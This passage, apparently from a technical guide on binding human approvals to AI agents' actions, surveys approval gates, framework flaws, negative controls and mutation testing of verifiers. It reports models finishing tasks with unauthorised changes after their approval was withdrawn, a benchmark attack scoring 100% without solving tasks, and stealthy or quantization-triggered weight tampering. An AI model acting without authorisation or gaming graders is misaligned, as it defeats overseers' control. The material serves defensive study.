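A checker that accepts small differences, instead of requiring an exact match, can miss tampering. Ordinary differences between platforms affected about 0.2% of the weights in one common format, usually by much less than an attacker's smallest direct edit. But a checker that must allow for several possible environments would also miss up to about 2 million scattered edits in a model with 1.5 billion weights. Careful edits are even harder to catch. Liu and Tsai made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by changing the numbers for a single word, each by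 a small amount, and none of their statistical tests detected the change. The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

Checking a random sample is no better against small edits. If an attacker has changed m of a model's N blocks, a checker who rebuilds k of them finds a changed one with probability of at least

```
1 − e^(−km/N)
```

A 7-billion-weight model has about 27 million blocks. If 100 of them are bad, a 95% chance of finding one requires rebuilding roughly 810,000.

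Liu and Tsai recommend making the compiler setting the default, which llama.cpp's developers had not done by September 2026. They also recommend that whoever quantizes a model sign a manifest of the inputs: the digest of the original weights, the exact recipe, the calibration data, the build environment and other contents such as the chat template. Independent rebuilders would repeat the work and publish signed results in a public log that nobody can edit without being detected, so ordinary users could check a download without rebuilding it.

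The evidence comes from one program and a few models, and quantization on graphics processors may need a different solution. The remedy also assumes that the original weights are trustworthy. Researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision and become harmful only after quantization. Every honest rebuilder would reproduce such a quantized file exactly, so the log would show only matches.

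## Binding an approval to the action that runs

Suppose a manager at the invoice company approves the agent's deployment request at 10:00, and the deployment program carries it out at 10:20. If somebody changes the request or a file it relies on in between, the program runs something the manager did not approve. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program checks a condition and then acts on the result after the condition has changed.

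Agents are prone to this because they read, plan and act over many steps. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 66 tasks to measure it. Rewriting the prompt, monitoring outside data for changes and fusing tools together reduced the rate of such flaws in the agents' runs from 12% to 8%. Because most of the problem remained, the program that performs the action should also check the approval itself.

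### Four cases

If the gate records only that a manager approved "the invoice deployment", the request could change while it waits in a file. The policy's limit of 6 replicas would stop a change from 4 to 40, but not a change from 4 to 6 or a switch to another reviewed image. The gate should therefore store a digest of the request's arguments, in canonical form, with the approval, then recompute it before execution and refuse the request if the two digests differ. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compares this to European rules for online payments, which tie a payer's authentication code to the amount and payee that the payer saw.

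A digest of the request doesn't cover files that the request relies on. The deployment program might read the address of the billing database from `settings.yaml`. If someone changes that address after the approval, the request stays the same, but the new copies of the program connect to a different database. The approval therefore also needs a digest of everything the action depends on.

The gate may also receive the approved request twice, perhaps because a network fault made the agent retry. A repeat one minute later might do no harm, but a repeat next week could replace a newer build with this one. Each approval therefore needs a single-use identifier, which the gate marks as used before it acts. If the gate marked it afterwards, a crash between the two steps would leave the approval usable. However, if the gate crashes after marking the identifier, the deployment may not have happened,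 and the company will need a new approval to retry it.

Finally, the manager might learn at 10:10 that the fix is faulty and withdraw the approval. A gate that made its only check at 10:05 and put the job in a queue would still deploy it. The gate has to check again at the moment of commit, when the change takes lasting effect. (A Git commit is something else, a saved snapshot of a project's files.)

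Together, the four safeguards look like this:

```
when the manager approves, store:
    id, SHA256(request), SHA256(dependencies), expiry time

when the deployment is about to run, in one indivisible step:
    if id is unknown, withdrawn, expired or used:   refuse
    if SHA256(request) has changed:                 refuse
    if SHA256(dependencies) has changed:            refuse
    mark id as used
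    deploy
```

"Indivisible" means that no other program can change anything between the first check and the deployment.

### Authority sets

The hardest line to implement is the one about dependencies, because somebody has to list them. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, calls the list an authority set. For a repository R and a task t, A(R, t) is the set of files in R that the task is configured to read, including the file presented for approval. If S is the set of files that the approval's digest covers, then:

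```
the approval is sound if   A(R, t) ⊆ S
the approval is exact if   A(R, t) = S
```

An approval is sound if it covers every file that affects the action, and exact if it also stays valid when unrelated files change. If a tool loads a whole folder, as the billing program does with `plugins`, the digest must cover the list of files in the folder as well as their contents.

Hossen examined the history of 20 public repositories. Of 5,251 commits, 542 changed a file in the authority set, and 296 of those (55%) did not change the approved file. A check on the approved file alone would have missed all 296, although they were ordinary development work. One repository accounted for 130 of the 296, and excluding it lowers the share to 44%. Hossen also chose repositories in which the approved file relies on others, so these percentages don't describe software projects in general.

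In one demonstration on a local copy, Hossen edited a settings file to lower the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from 1 to 0. The approved file was the policy program that read this setting. That program hadn't changed, so a check on it accepted the edit, but a check on the authority set refused it.

The simplest repair is to approve a Git commit and run exactly that commit. This covers every file in the repository and suits a single deployment, so the invoice company should do it. It doesn't suit a standing approval, such as permission for the agent to run a test command all month, because any later commit would end the approval. In the 20 repositories, a standing approval tied to the authority set would have needed renewal on about one commit in ten. Neither method covers things outside the repository, such as the packages a build downloads.

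An agent that has read the repository can still leave necessary files out of the set. In June 2026 Hossen asked two coding agents, Codex CLI 0.142.4 and Claude Code 2.1.196, to name the set for four tasks. Their records covered every necessary file in 59 of 62 usable runs, and the digest was correct in 61. But 16 runs on the same deployment produced five different sets. That deployment used Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from text files, and two of the records left out all 42 Terraform files, with nothing in their form to show the omission.

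Hossen therefore recommends that the gate compute the digest itself and take the list of files from a source it can check, such as the deployment tool's record of its inputs, a reviewed manifest, or a rule that covers whole folders. The agent's list is still useful as a suggestion. Listing the files is hard for people too. When Hossen audited 30 draft sets, only 8 needed no change, and 10 had to be excluded, mostly because the audit couldn't complete them.

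### Approval laundering

An approval can name the right command and cover the right files but still omit some of what the command does. Two papers from September 2026 call this approval laundering, though they define it slightly differently.

Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tested Claude Code on harmless tasks with no attacker. In one task, the user had approved an exact command for making a Git commit. The project had a hook, a small program that Git runs automatically, which added every changed file to the commit. In 9 of 20 runs, the agent ran exactly the approved command, but the commit included an edit the user hadn't meant to include. Wang put the hook in the project, so this result doesn't show how often the problem occurs elsewhere.

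Wang then designed an approval token that ties an approval to the user, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. When Wang replayed 118 recorded runs, the token stopped every case in which a different agent or session had used the approval. It changed the outcome in only one of the 20 runs with the hook, because the hook altered none of the seven recorded fields. Wang's working draft covers only one product, but the limit applies more widely, because a digest of a command can't show what the command will start.

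Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, define the missing property. The approval record should list every kind of effect that the approved action could have, including those of any programs it starts:

```
for every possible run of the action:
    effects(run) ⊆ effects listed in the approval
```

Of 111 approval records compared with what then ran, 40 omitted at least one kind of effect, such as writing a file or using the network. General knowledge about the commands, for instance that installing a package usually writes files, reduced the count to 17. Information available in the project before the run reduced it to 13.

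In a separate test on 17 workflows, Zhang and colleagues predicted each workflow's effects from the project's files. They predicted exactly the right kinds of effects in 13 workflows, compared with 9 when they used the command alone. Adding the predictions to the approval records cut omitted effects from 10 to 3. However, the categories are broad, so an approver who learns that a command writes files still doesn't know which files. Cautious predictions can also include effects that never happen, which leads to unnecessary approval requests.

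Another approach is to inspect the changes before they become permanent. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a program called EffectMatch. In the paper's example, an application approves marking invoice 4711 as paid, but a database rule also adds a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch makes the update inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database can still undo. It compares the actual changes with the approved ones, finds the notification and undoes both changes.

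In a test on 206 public business tasks, EffectMatch allowed every correct run and prevented every incorrect change. Someone must first specify the permitted changes, though, and some actions can't wait inside a transaction. If an outside bank receives a payment request but its reply is lost, EffectMatch records the outcome as unknown and stops any later steps that depend on it.

The invoice company could use both methods. If a new build changes the customer database when it starts, the approval should mention the change, and the company could inspect it inside a transaction before accepting it.

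### Commit-time authorization

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approval flaws in agent products. Thirteen concern OpenClaw (fixed in versions 2026.2.14 to 2026.8.1), two concern the code editor Cursor (fixed in version 1.3), and two concern Claude Code (fixed in versions 2.1.84 and 2.1.179).

In 12 of the 17 advisories, the approval didn't cover what the product did, even though nothing had changed between the approval and the action. In one, the approval screen omitted some of a command's arguments, and in another, an approval for one machine also worked on a different machine. In the other 5, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed, for example when a script's content was different or a policy had become stricter. Checking again just before the action ran would have helped with those 5, but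 the other 12 also needed a fuller description of the approved action. Because so many of the advisories are for one product, the sample can't show how common each fault is.

Each fix checks a single fact. Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, which requires a complete justification when the change takes effect. It has five parts:

- an approval that is still valid and names the exact action
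- the facts on which the approval rests, such as the version of a file
- any earlier steps that had to finish first
- a match between the approved action and the one about to run
- permission to act by this route, for example because nobody has cancelled the task

All five parts must belong to the same approval. Suppose Ana approves the deployment when `settings.yaml` is at version 7. The file moves to version 8, and Ben approves the deployment with that version but then withdraws his approval. Ana's approval is still valid, and version 8 is current, so a gate that checks each condition separately would find nothing wrong. But nobody's valid approval covers a deployment with version 8. The gate needs the upper of these two rules:

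```
right:  one approval meets every condition
wrong:  for every condition, some approval meets it
```

A program called CommitGate checks for one complete justification. The system that makes the change repeats the check in the same indivisible operation as the change. A single database can use a lock for this, but the invoice company's approvals and production system are separate services, so the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact action. The system making the change uses up the reservation as it acts. If the manager withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the deployment can still run until the reservation expires. A shorter reservation reduces this risk, but it may expire before a slow program can use it.

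Santos-Grueiro tested whether models notice by themselves when they are no longer authorised to make a change. Five models carried out 18 tasks whose instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the facts behind it still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed one of those facts. The table shows the number of runs in which the model, with no gate to stop it, finished the task by making an unauthorised change.

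| Model | Without a notice | With a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter blocked the others. The stronger models nearly always followed a notice, but a manager can withdraw an approval after the model has read its last message.

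In another test, GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed bugs in a real code library and tried to publish the fixes after losing approval for production. A release service that checked only the code versions published all 12 fixes, and all 12 passed their tests. A service that also checked the approval published none of them to production. In 11 of 12 runs, the agent instead published to a staging system. It had separate approval for staging, and its instructions named staging as the fallback.

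The protected service was almost certain to get a perfect score because it used the same rule as the scoring program. The comparison with weaker checks is more informative. Rereading the approval just before sending a request caught approvals that had already been withdrawn but missed those withdrawn between the rereading and the change, while the reservation method caught both.

On average, CommitGate took less than a millisecond longer than a simpler authorization program that used the same reservations. But strict binding can block legitimate work. When 16 processes held approvals to change the same item at the same version, the first change made the other 15 out of date.

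Santos-Grueiro also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify a model of the design. In that model, every change has one complete, valid justification, and nobody can use a reservation twice or for a different action. The proofs assume that every change goes through the gate, that the check and the change happen as one indivisible step, and that the policy includes every relevant fact. They don't show that the working software matches the model.

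### How agent frameworks compare

Many developers rely on the approval step built into their agent framework. Kodathala and colleagues compared ten frameworks in October 2026, testing nine and reviewing the code of the tenth, OpenClaw 2026.10.3. The table lists the eight approval mechanisms where they could test whether the approved arguments were the ones that ran.

| Framework | Version | What runs after approval | Can an approval work twice? |
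|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.23.1 | The approved arguments | Yes, if saved state is rolled back |
| AutoGen (code approval) | 0.7.5 | The approved code | No, it asks every time |
| MCP Python SDK | 2.3.0 | The arguments held on the server | Not applicable |
| Google ADK | 2.12.0 | The approved arguments, unless someone edits the stored session | Yes, if saved state is rolled back |
| LangGraph | 1.2.15 | Whatever is in saved state | Yes, if saved state is rolled back |
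| Agno | 3.1.3 | Whatever is in saved state | Yes, if saved state is rolled back |
| Pydantic AI | 2.56.0 | Whatever is in the message history it receives | Yes, if saved state is rolled back |
| CrewAI (check before a tool call) | 1.15.27 | Arguments that later code may have changed | No, it asks every time |

A framework usually saves the task's state when it pauses for approval, then reloads it to continue. In LangGraph and Agno, a plain "approve" applies to whatever arguments the reloaded state contains. In five of the frameworks, rolling back to an earlier copy of the state also restores an approval that the agent has already used. Storing the identifiers of used approvals outside the saved state would prevent this.

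A newer version doesn't necessarily fix these faults. An earlier paper reported that Agno versions 2.5.6 to 3.0.9 could run a call with arguments other than those approved. Kodathala and colleagues repeated the test on 3.0.9, 3.0.10 and 3.1.3 and found the same fault in all three. Version 3.1.3 blocked a simple repeat of the same call, but an approval could still be used twice after a rollback. These findings date from October 2026, so developers should repeat the tests on the version they use.

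Even when the arguments are fixed, a system may not run a check when it commits the action. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain 1.4.4 and the OpenHands SDK 1.47.0 don't reread the approval or outside data when an approved tool runs. LangChain made 28 unauthorised changes across 23 runs in which something had changed after the model's request. In matching runs, an added check before the tool ran, backed by another in the database, refused all 28.

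The table describes each framework's defaults, and developers can add the missing safeguards. The invoice company's gate is already separate from the agent. If the gate stores the approved request and its identifier, and the deployment program runs only that stored copy, a change to the framework's saved state can't alter the deployment.

### What the approver sees

The invoice company's approval screen should show the request itself, not the agent's summary. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that use a web browser. A web page controls the labels on its buttons, and its text can influence the model, so a confirmation based on a label or on the model's output may be false. In the paper's example, a button labelled "Save draft" would transfer 5,000 to a stranger.

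The card works in five steps:

1. The browser marks which text came from the user and which came from the page.
2. Before an action that could be irreversible, ordinary code reads the real destination, recipient and amount from the form.
3. The browser shows these details in its own window, outside the page's control, with refusal as the default.
4. It adds a warning if the user never mentioned the recipient or amount, or if the user's task didn't call for such an action.
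5. As the request leaves, the browser compares its recipient and amount with the approved ones, and cancels the request if they differ.

The test had 24 scenarios. With the card, no attack succeeded on any model. Without it, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time according to the paper's abstract, or 80% to 100% according to its introduction. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks, and the card wrongly blocked none. The card contained enough information to catch these attacks, but a program played the user, and real users might not read the card.

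For the invoice deployment, a card might look like this:

```
DEPLOY TO PRODUCTION
service:    invoice
replicas:   4 (now running: 4)
image:      sha256:3f9a1c7e..., built from reviewed commit 8c21
settings:   1 file changed since the last deployment

Agent's note (not checked): "deploy the rounding fix"

[ REFUSE ]     approve
```

Kodathala and colleagues tested a similar card on 15 language models acting as approvers, a job that some companies already give to models. The models refused 30% of harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw a card made from the actual request. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the researchers had used placeholder text instead of real messages. Without the refusals caused by placeholder text, the figure would have been about 2%.

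The agent's note can undo the card's benefit. In tests with a simulated person who always believed the agent, false descriptions led to a harmful action 54% of the time, with or without the card. Removing the agent's note from the card reduced this to 5%. The language models did equally well with or without the note. If a person approves deployments, the invoice company should probably hide the note until the manager asks for it.

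### Approval fatigue

People who receive many approval requests tend to start approving them without reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Several of the safeguards above make it worse, because every changed file or expired approval can produce another request. A compromised agent could also send many requests deliberately. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on the number of requests in any of the seven approval mechanisms where they could measure this. In five frameworks, one model turn produced 20 waiting requests.

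Their own design allows one waiting request per session, merges duplicates and locks out an agent after three refusals. Against a simulated approver who made occasional mistakes, flooding always succeeded without these limits and still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with them. The researchers chose the approver's error rate, so these figures don't predict how people would behave, but they suggest that limits alone aren't enough.

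Letting an agent repeat similar actions without asking reduces the number of requests but makes each decision more important. In one test, an agent tried to use an approval for a different recipient. An "allow similar" option reduced the agent's success rate from 20% to 0% against a fairly attentive simulated approver. Against a careless one, the rate rose from 30% to 70% because one careless approval also covered later actions.

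The invoice company could save the manager's attention for decisions that need it. The policy might let the agent restart the current build with the same settings, and require approval only for a new build, a changed settings file or a different number of replicas. The company would have to choose these exceptions carefully, because an approval step can't stop anything the policy already allows.

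Even a careful manager might approve last week's build, forgetting about the rounding bug. The digests would match and the identifier would be unused, so the gate would allow the deployment. A warning on the card that this build is older than the one now running would make the manager more likely to notice the mistake.

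## Negative controls and whether a gate can refuse

On most days, the coding agent sends the invoice company's gate only acceptable requests, so a working gate leaves the same log as a broken one that allows everything. To tell them apart, engineers send requests the gate must refuse (negative controls) and requests it must accept (positive controls).

### Controls in the laboratory

In a laboratory, a negative control is a sample that should show no effect, and a positive control is one that should. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a search for compounds that stop bacteria from growing biofilm, a protective layer. The researchers leave some samples untreated, so biofilm should grow there, and treat others with an antibiotic that blocks it completely. If no biofilm grew in the untreated samples, a useless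 compound would appear to work. If biofilm grew despite the antibiotic, the experiment might miss a compound that does work.

Laboratories that test for the COVID-19 virus typically run both controls with every batch, according to *Nucleic Acid-Based Diagnostic Tests for the Detection SARS-CoV-2*. The positive control contains material from the virus and goes through the whole procedure, so a positive result shows that every step works. The negative control contains none, so a positive result there suggests contamination from another sample. Both need to be run each time because a reagent may have spoiled since the last batch. A gate can also stop working between tests, for example when it fails to load a list.

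The names can be confusing because a gate's negative control does the same job as a virus test's positive control. It shows that the gate can detect a fault, just as the positive control shows that the test can detect virus. Each control is named after the result it should produce.

Scientists don't use the terms consistently either. Hunter and colleagues found "negative control" used for a group that receives no treatment, a group that receives the usual treatment, and a separate population that should not respond. A team testing a gate can avoid this confusion by writing the expected result beside each control.

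### Why a gate needs both kinds

A gate can pass every negative control by refusing everything, or every positive control by accepting everything. Overall accuracy can hide either failure. If the invoice company has 18 negative controls and 2 positive ones, a gate that refuses all 20 is right 90% of the time, even though nobody could deploy anything through it.

Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, use a measure that avoids this problem, the Matthews correlation. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfect agreement with the correct answers. If the gate accepts *a* good cases and refuses *b*, and accepts *c* bad cases and refuses *d*, then:

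```
strength = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))
```

A gate that always gives the same answer scores 0 by convention, because the numerator and denominator are both zero. A gate that accepted both good requests and wrongly accepted one of the 18 bad ones would score 34/√1836, or about 0.79. The difference is much smaller when measured by the percentage of correct decisions, which is 90% for a gate that refuses everything and 95% for the gate that makes one mistake.

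The same gate can wrongly allow some requests and wrongly refuse others, especially when a language model does the checking. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) tested models that controlled a lock under a policy with seven conditions. With the full policy in its prompt, Mistral Small 24B unlocked in 106 of 120 cases where it should have refused. Llama 3.3 70B completed only 17 of 60 legitimate requests, often stating that all the checks had passed and then stopping without acting. Negative controls alone would not have revealed this failure to complete legitimate requests. Giving the check to a separate model reduced wrongful unlocking on average, but one of these checkers rejected 40% of legitimate requests.

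### One change at a time

The most useful negative control differs from a valid request in a single respect, so it tests one check. If a request names the wrong service and an unknown image and asks for 4,000 replicas, a refusal shows that at least one check works, but not which one.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds cases like this to test the programs that grade coding agents. For each bug, it submits a correct fix, an empty fix, and the correct fix with one of its added lines removed. A grading program that only checked whether the code had changed would reject the empty fix but accept the incomplete one.

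*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test on cryptographic proofs that a model had computed a particular score. The test left the proof unchanged but altered details that tie the score to one request, model and configuration. An ordinary proof stayed valid after all six kinds of change, but the paper's own system, which also checks those details, rejected all six.

For the invoice company, the valid case is a request from the coding agent to deploy a reviewed image of `invoice` to production with 4 replicas, which a manager has approved. A small set of controls could look like this:

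| Change to the valid request | Expected result |
|---|---|
| None | Accept |
| The fields are in a different order | Accept |
| 6 replicas | Accept |
| 7 replicas | Refuse: too many replicas |
| Another agent sends it | Refuse: caller not permitted |
| The action is `delete` | Refuse: action not permitted |
| The service is `payments` | Refuse: service not permitted |
| The environment is `staging` | Refuse: environment not permitted |
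| A reviewed image of the payment program | Refuse: image belongs to another service |
| One character of the digest is different | Refuse: image not reviewed |
| An extra `command` field | Refuse: unknown field |
| No `replicas` field | Refuse: missing field |
| 5 replicas, with an approval for 4 | Refuse: approval doesn't match |
| An approval that the gate has already used | Refuse: approval used |
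| The policy engine is switched off | Refuse: no decision |

The requests for 6 and 7 replicas test both sides of the limit. A request for 400 would be a weaker control, because the gate would still refuse it if somebody had raised the limit to 100.

Each changed request also needs its own matching approval, except in the two rows that test approvals. Otherwise, the request for 7 replicas would differ from the valid case in two respects. The gate could refuse it because the manager had approved only 4, even if someone had deleted the replica limit.

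The positive controls would deploy the program if they reached production. The company should therefore run the set on a copy of the gate, with a harmless stand-in for the deployment program. But a copy can come to differ from the live gate, so it also makes sense to send the live gate a negative control occasionally. The safest choice is one that would do little damage if the gate wrongly accepted it, such as a request for 7 replicas of the build already running.

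The test should also check the reason for each refusal. Gatekeeper is a program that applies Open Policy Agent's rules to the Kubernetes system. Its testing tool returns exit status 1 when a request breaks a rule, but also when the tool can't read a file, according to Open Policy Agent's *The gator CLI*. A test that checked only the status would count a misspelt file name as a successful refusal. Open Policy Agent says the tool can also run test cases that specify how many violations to expect and what text their messages should contain.

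The invoice company's policy returns only `true` or `false`, without a reason. The company could add separate rules that log reasons but can't allow a request.

### Vacuous passes

Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, defines a vacuous pass as an acceptance given although an intended check was missing, bypassed or had nothing meaningful to examine. One common cause is a rule about every item in a list:

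```
every statement in the list is valid
```

In logic, and in most programming languages, this is true when the list is empty. Requiring at least one statement isn't always enough, because the list might contain a statement about something else. The rule has to name what must be there:

```
the list contains a statement of the required type,
and that statement is valid
```

Cosign, the Sigstore project's tool for signing container images and checking signed statements about them, had a flaw of this kind. According to NVD's *CVE-2022-35929*, an August 2022 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, versions before 1.10.1 could report success when a user asked to check for one type of statement and the image had only a validly signed statement of another type. One public image had a `vuln` statement, about known vulnerabilities, but no `spdx` statement, which lists a program's components.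 A request to check the `spdx` statement still succeeded.

The right control for this flaw was an image with a valid signed statement of the wrong type. An image with no signed statements would not have revealed it, because the flaw appeared only when the image had at least one valid statement.

Cosign later had another flaw caused by a missing comparison. Sigstore's public log lets people notice if somebody else signs something in their name. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22703*, Cosign versions before 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 could accept a signed package whose log entry was for something else. An attacker who had stolen a signing key could attach any genuine log entry, so the key's owner could not audit the signature through the log.

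Developers sometimes allow vacuous passes on purpose. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates that check an AI agent's tool calls. If a gate crashes, the system records the error and lets the call through, so that faults in the gates don't block legitimate work. This is reasonable in an experiment on how many tasks an agent completes. A deployment gate that did the same would let through any attacker who found an input that crashed the check.

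A model acting as a gate can also fail to respond to what it is meant to check. On Wang and Qi's platform, a language model scored sets of training data before the platform used them to change an agent. Its instructions were to reward variety and give a lower score if a few starting tasks dominated. As deployed, it gave 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data, and it gave the same score when the researchers removed every mention of imbalance. They found no response at all in 9 of 37 configurations, and none produced an error message.

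The researchers recommend testing such a gate by removing the property it should measure and checking that the score changes. They also found that a precise limit worked better than a general instruction. When the prompt said to give a score of at most 0.10 if one starting task made up more than half of the data, the model did so in all 16 settings where one task exceeded that share.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) uses 69 agent loops to identify more ways a gate can accept bad work. In 14 instances, a file kept its structure but lost its content, and the gate checked only the structure. In another case, the agent's prompt contained a requirement that the gate never checked. The researchers chose the tasks and wrote the gates themselves, so they caution that the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

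### Hill's verifier and the outside audit

Erik Hill, an independent researcher, wrote a verifier for published claims about AI agents and software tools. Each claim comes as a bundle of evidence files, their SHA-256 digests and a few headline numbers. The verifier checks the digests and recalculates the numbers from the evidence. If everything agrees, the numbers go into a public registry.

In 2026 an outside engineer, Giulio D'Erme, audited it. He took a bundle whose evidence contained 3 verdicts and changed the declared count to 9999. He then replaced the contents of the evidence file with `null`, which means "no value" in JSON, and recorded the new file's correct digest. The verifier accepted the bundle. The digest check passed because it only compared the recorded digest with the file now in the bundle. The recalculation found no contradiction because the file had no verdicts to count.

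Hill already had a tampered bundle with a wrong digest, and the verifier refused it. But that control covered only an attacker who changes a file without updating its digest. Testing the recalculation separately requires a control with false evidence and a correct digest.

After adopting D'Erme's fix, Hill found four more ways to get a false bundle accepted:

- The verifier compared only numbers, so writing the declared count as the text `"9999"`, in quotation marks, avoided the comparison.
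- It did not require a check for every evidence file, so an attacker could delete the check that would have exposed a false number.
- It gave no weight to a severity label it didn't recognise, which could hide a failed test.
- It compared certain identifying values only if the evidence file contained them, so deleting them avoided the comparison.

The last of these shows why the invoice controls include a request with no `replicas` field. The verifier refused the bundle and reported the mismatch when Hill replaced the identifying values with wrong ones, but when he deleted them, it accepted the bundle and reported that they agreed. A control that tested only a wrong value would have passed without revealing that the verifier accepted missing values.

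### One capital letter

In the severity case, every step of the calculation ran normally. The evidence recorded five security tests. A critical-severity test had a weight of 8, a high one 4 and a medium one 2. The vulnerability score was the weight of the failed tests divided by the total weight, so a higher score was worse. One medium test had been cut short and didn't count.

| Test | Result | Honest label | Weight | Altered label | Weight |
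|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passed | `critical` | 8 | `critical` | 8 |
| 2 | Failed | `critical` | 8 | `Critical` | 0 |
| 3 | Passed | `high` | 4 | `high` | 4 |
| 4 | Failed | `med` | 2 | `Med` | 0 |
| 5 | Cut short | `med` | not counted | `Med` | not counted |

The verifier treated `Critical`, with a capital C, as an unknown label and gave it a weight of 0. The calculation changed as follows:

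```
honest:   (8 + 2) / (8 + 8 + 4 + 2) = 10/22 ≈ 0.45
altered:  (0 + 0) / (8 + 0 + 4 + 0) =  0/12 = 0
```

Hill declared a score of 0 in the altered bundle and recorded the changed file's digest correctly. The verifier also calculated 0, so it accepted the bundle. The evidence still listed the failed tests, but the registry would have shown a perfect security score.

The code followed the written specification, which gave any unknown severity a weight of 0. This rule is an open default, and Hill fixed it by refusing any label outside the list of known ones. A negative control with one misspelt label would have exposed the problem, but none of the project's tests then referred to severity.

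### Disabling each refusal

Four faults found by hand don't show how many others remain. Hill therefore used mutation testing, in which engineers deliberately damage a program in small ways and check whether its tests fail. If the tests still pass, they would also miss the same fault introduced by accident.

Whenever Hill's verifier found a problem, one line of its code added a reason to a list, and the verifier refused the bundle if the list wasn't empty. He disabled these refusal statements one at a time:

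```
for each refusal statement:
    make a copy of the verifier with that statement disabled
    run the ordinary tests on the copy
    check that it still accepts the known-good bundle
    check that it still refuses every tampered bundle
    if anything fails:   the statement is caught
    otherwise:           it survives

score = statements caught / statements tested
```

The hardened verifier had 112 refusal statements. When these were deleted one at a time, the tests detected 37 of the deletions, for a score of 0.330. Any one of the other 75 statements could have been removed without causing a test to fail.

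The project also had 16 tampered bundles, which Hill had made to prove that the verifier could refuse. On their own, they caught 10 of the 112 changes. They could not have caught more than 16, because each bundle can detect at most one change. A bundle that breaks one rule gets through only if the refusal for that rule is removed. If a bundle breaks two rules, removing either refusal doesn't let it through, because the verifier still refuses it for the other reason.

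Hill then fixed the four faults and added a tampered bundle for each. The fixes added seven refusal statements, and the tests caught only two of them. The tests now caught 39 of 119 statements, or 0.328, but still 37 of the original 112.

Hill then added 75 tests, one for each statement that had survived the first measurement. Each test required the verifier to give an exact list of reasons. The result was 112 of 119, or 0.941. After more work, Hill reached 143 of 143, excluding three further statements because no bundle could trigger them.

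The score fell four times during the project, each time because Hill had added refusals without tests. He now runs the measurement automatically whenever the code changes and requires a score of at least 0.99. An earlier version of this check, with a lower minimum score, caught a comparison he had added but forgotten to test. A full run with 143 statements took less than six minutes on his computer.

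The invoice company could use the same method on its policy by removing one of the allow rule's eight conditions at a time and running the controls. Without the condition on `service`, for example, the request for `payments` should get through. If every control still gives its expected result after a condition is removed, no control tests that condition.

The condition that lists the expected fields and the one that limits the number of replicas would both reject the request with no `replicas` field. That request is still worth keeping, but it can't show that either condition works by itself. The company needs the request with the extra `command` field to test the first condition and the request for 7 replicas to test the second.

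Zhang and colleagues delete checks in a similar way before they rely on a benchmark's official grading program. If they remove a check and none of their sample solutions exposes the loss, they don't use that task. Together with other tests, this revealed defects in official grading programs. Their paper also cites an attack that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any task, because the official program trusted the results of tests it ran in a place the agent could modify. The invoice company should therefore keep its controls and their results where the coding agent can't change them.

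### A perfect score from a failing test suite

When Hill first repeated the measurement after fixing the four faults, the score was 119 of 119. However, two tests were already failing before he disabled anything, because a new rule correctly refused two older bundles. The test program therefore reported a failure for every altered copy. The measuring script counted each failure as a catch, so it would have given the same score even if the tests had detected none of the alterations.

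His script now runs the tests on the unaltered verifier first and stops if any of them fail. This is a positive control for the measurement. Common mutation testing tools already include this check.

Hill reports seven times when his own tools reported success without measuring what they should have. In one, the verifier never started, but a script reported that it had refused all 16 tampered bundles, because the script counted any error as a refusal. Sending a known-good bundle as well would have exposed the mistake, because that bundle would also have been reported as refused.

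Another case shows the value of checking the reasons for refusals. On Windows, Git's usual conversion of line endings changed the digests of the project's files. The verifier still refused all 20 tampered bundles in the later version, but it refused 14 of them because of the changed digests, not for the reasons they were meant to demonstrate. A test that checked only whether the verifier refused these bundles would have passed. The known-good bundle revealed the problem, because the verifier refused it too.

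### How far the measurements go

Hill wrote the verifier, the tests, the measuring script and the paper, and all the bundles in the registry come from his projects. The only outside evidence is D'Erme's audit, which found real faults in the verifier but doesn't show that other verifiers have a similar share of untested refusals. Hill states these limits prominently and has published the code and measurements for others to check.

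The score favors the 75 tests over the four bug fixes, because Hill wrote the tests to fail when particular statements disappeared, and the score counts the statements whose removal makes a test fail. Most of the rise from 0.328 to 0.941 therefore shows that he completed a list of tasks. The four bug fixes had a different aim and involved much less work. It would be fairer to measure both repairs with a kind of damage that neither had targeted, such as changing a limit or reversing a comparison. Hill has proposed this but not done it.

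Some of the 75 surviving statements may have been unreachable, in which case deleting them would do no harm. Hill did not check each one at the time, but he later found inputs that triggered almost every refusal, and over the whole project he identified only five lines that no bundle could reach. The verifier had changed by then, so this doesn't settle how many of the original 75 were unreachable, but it suggests that few were.

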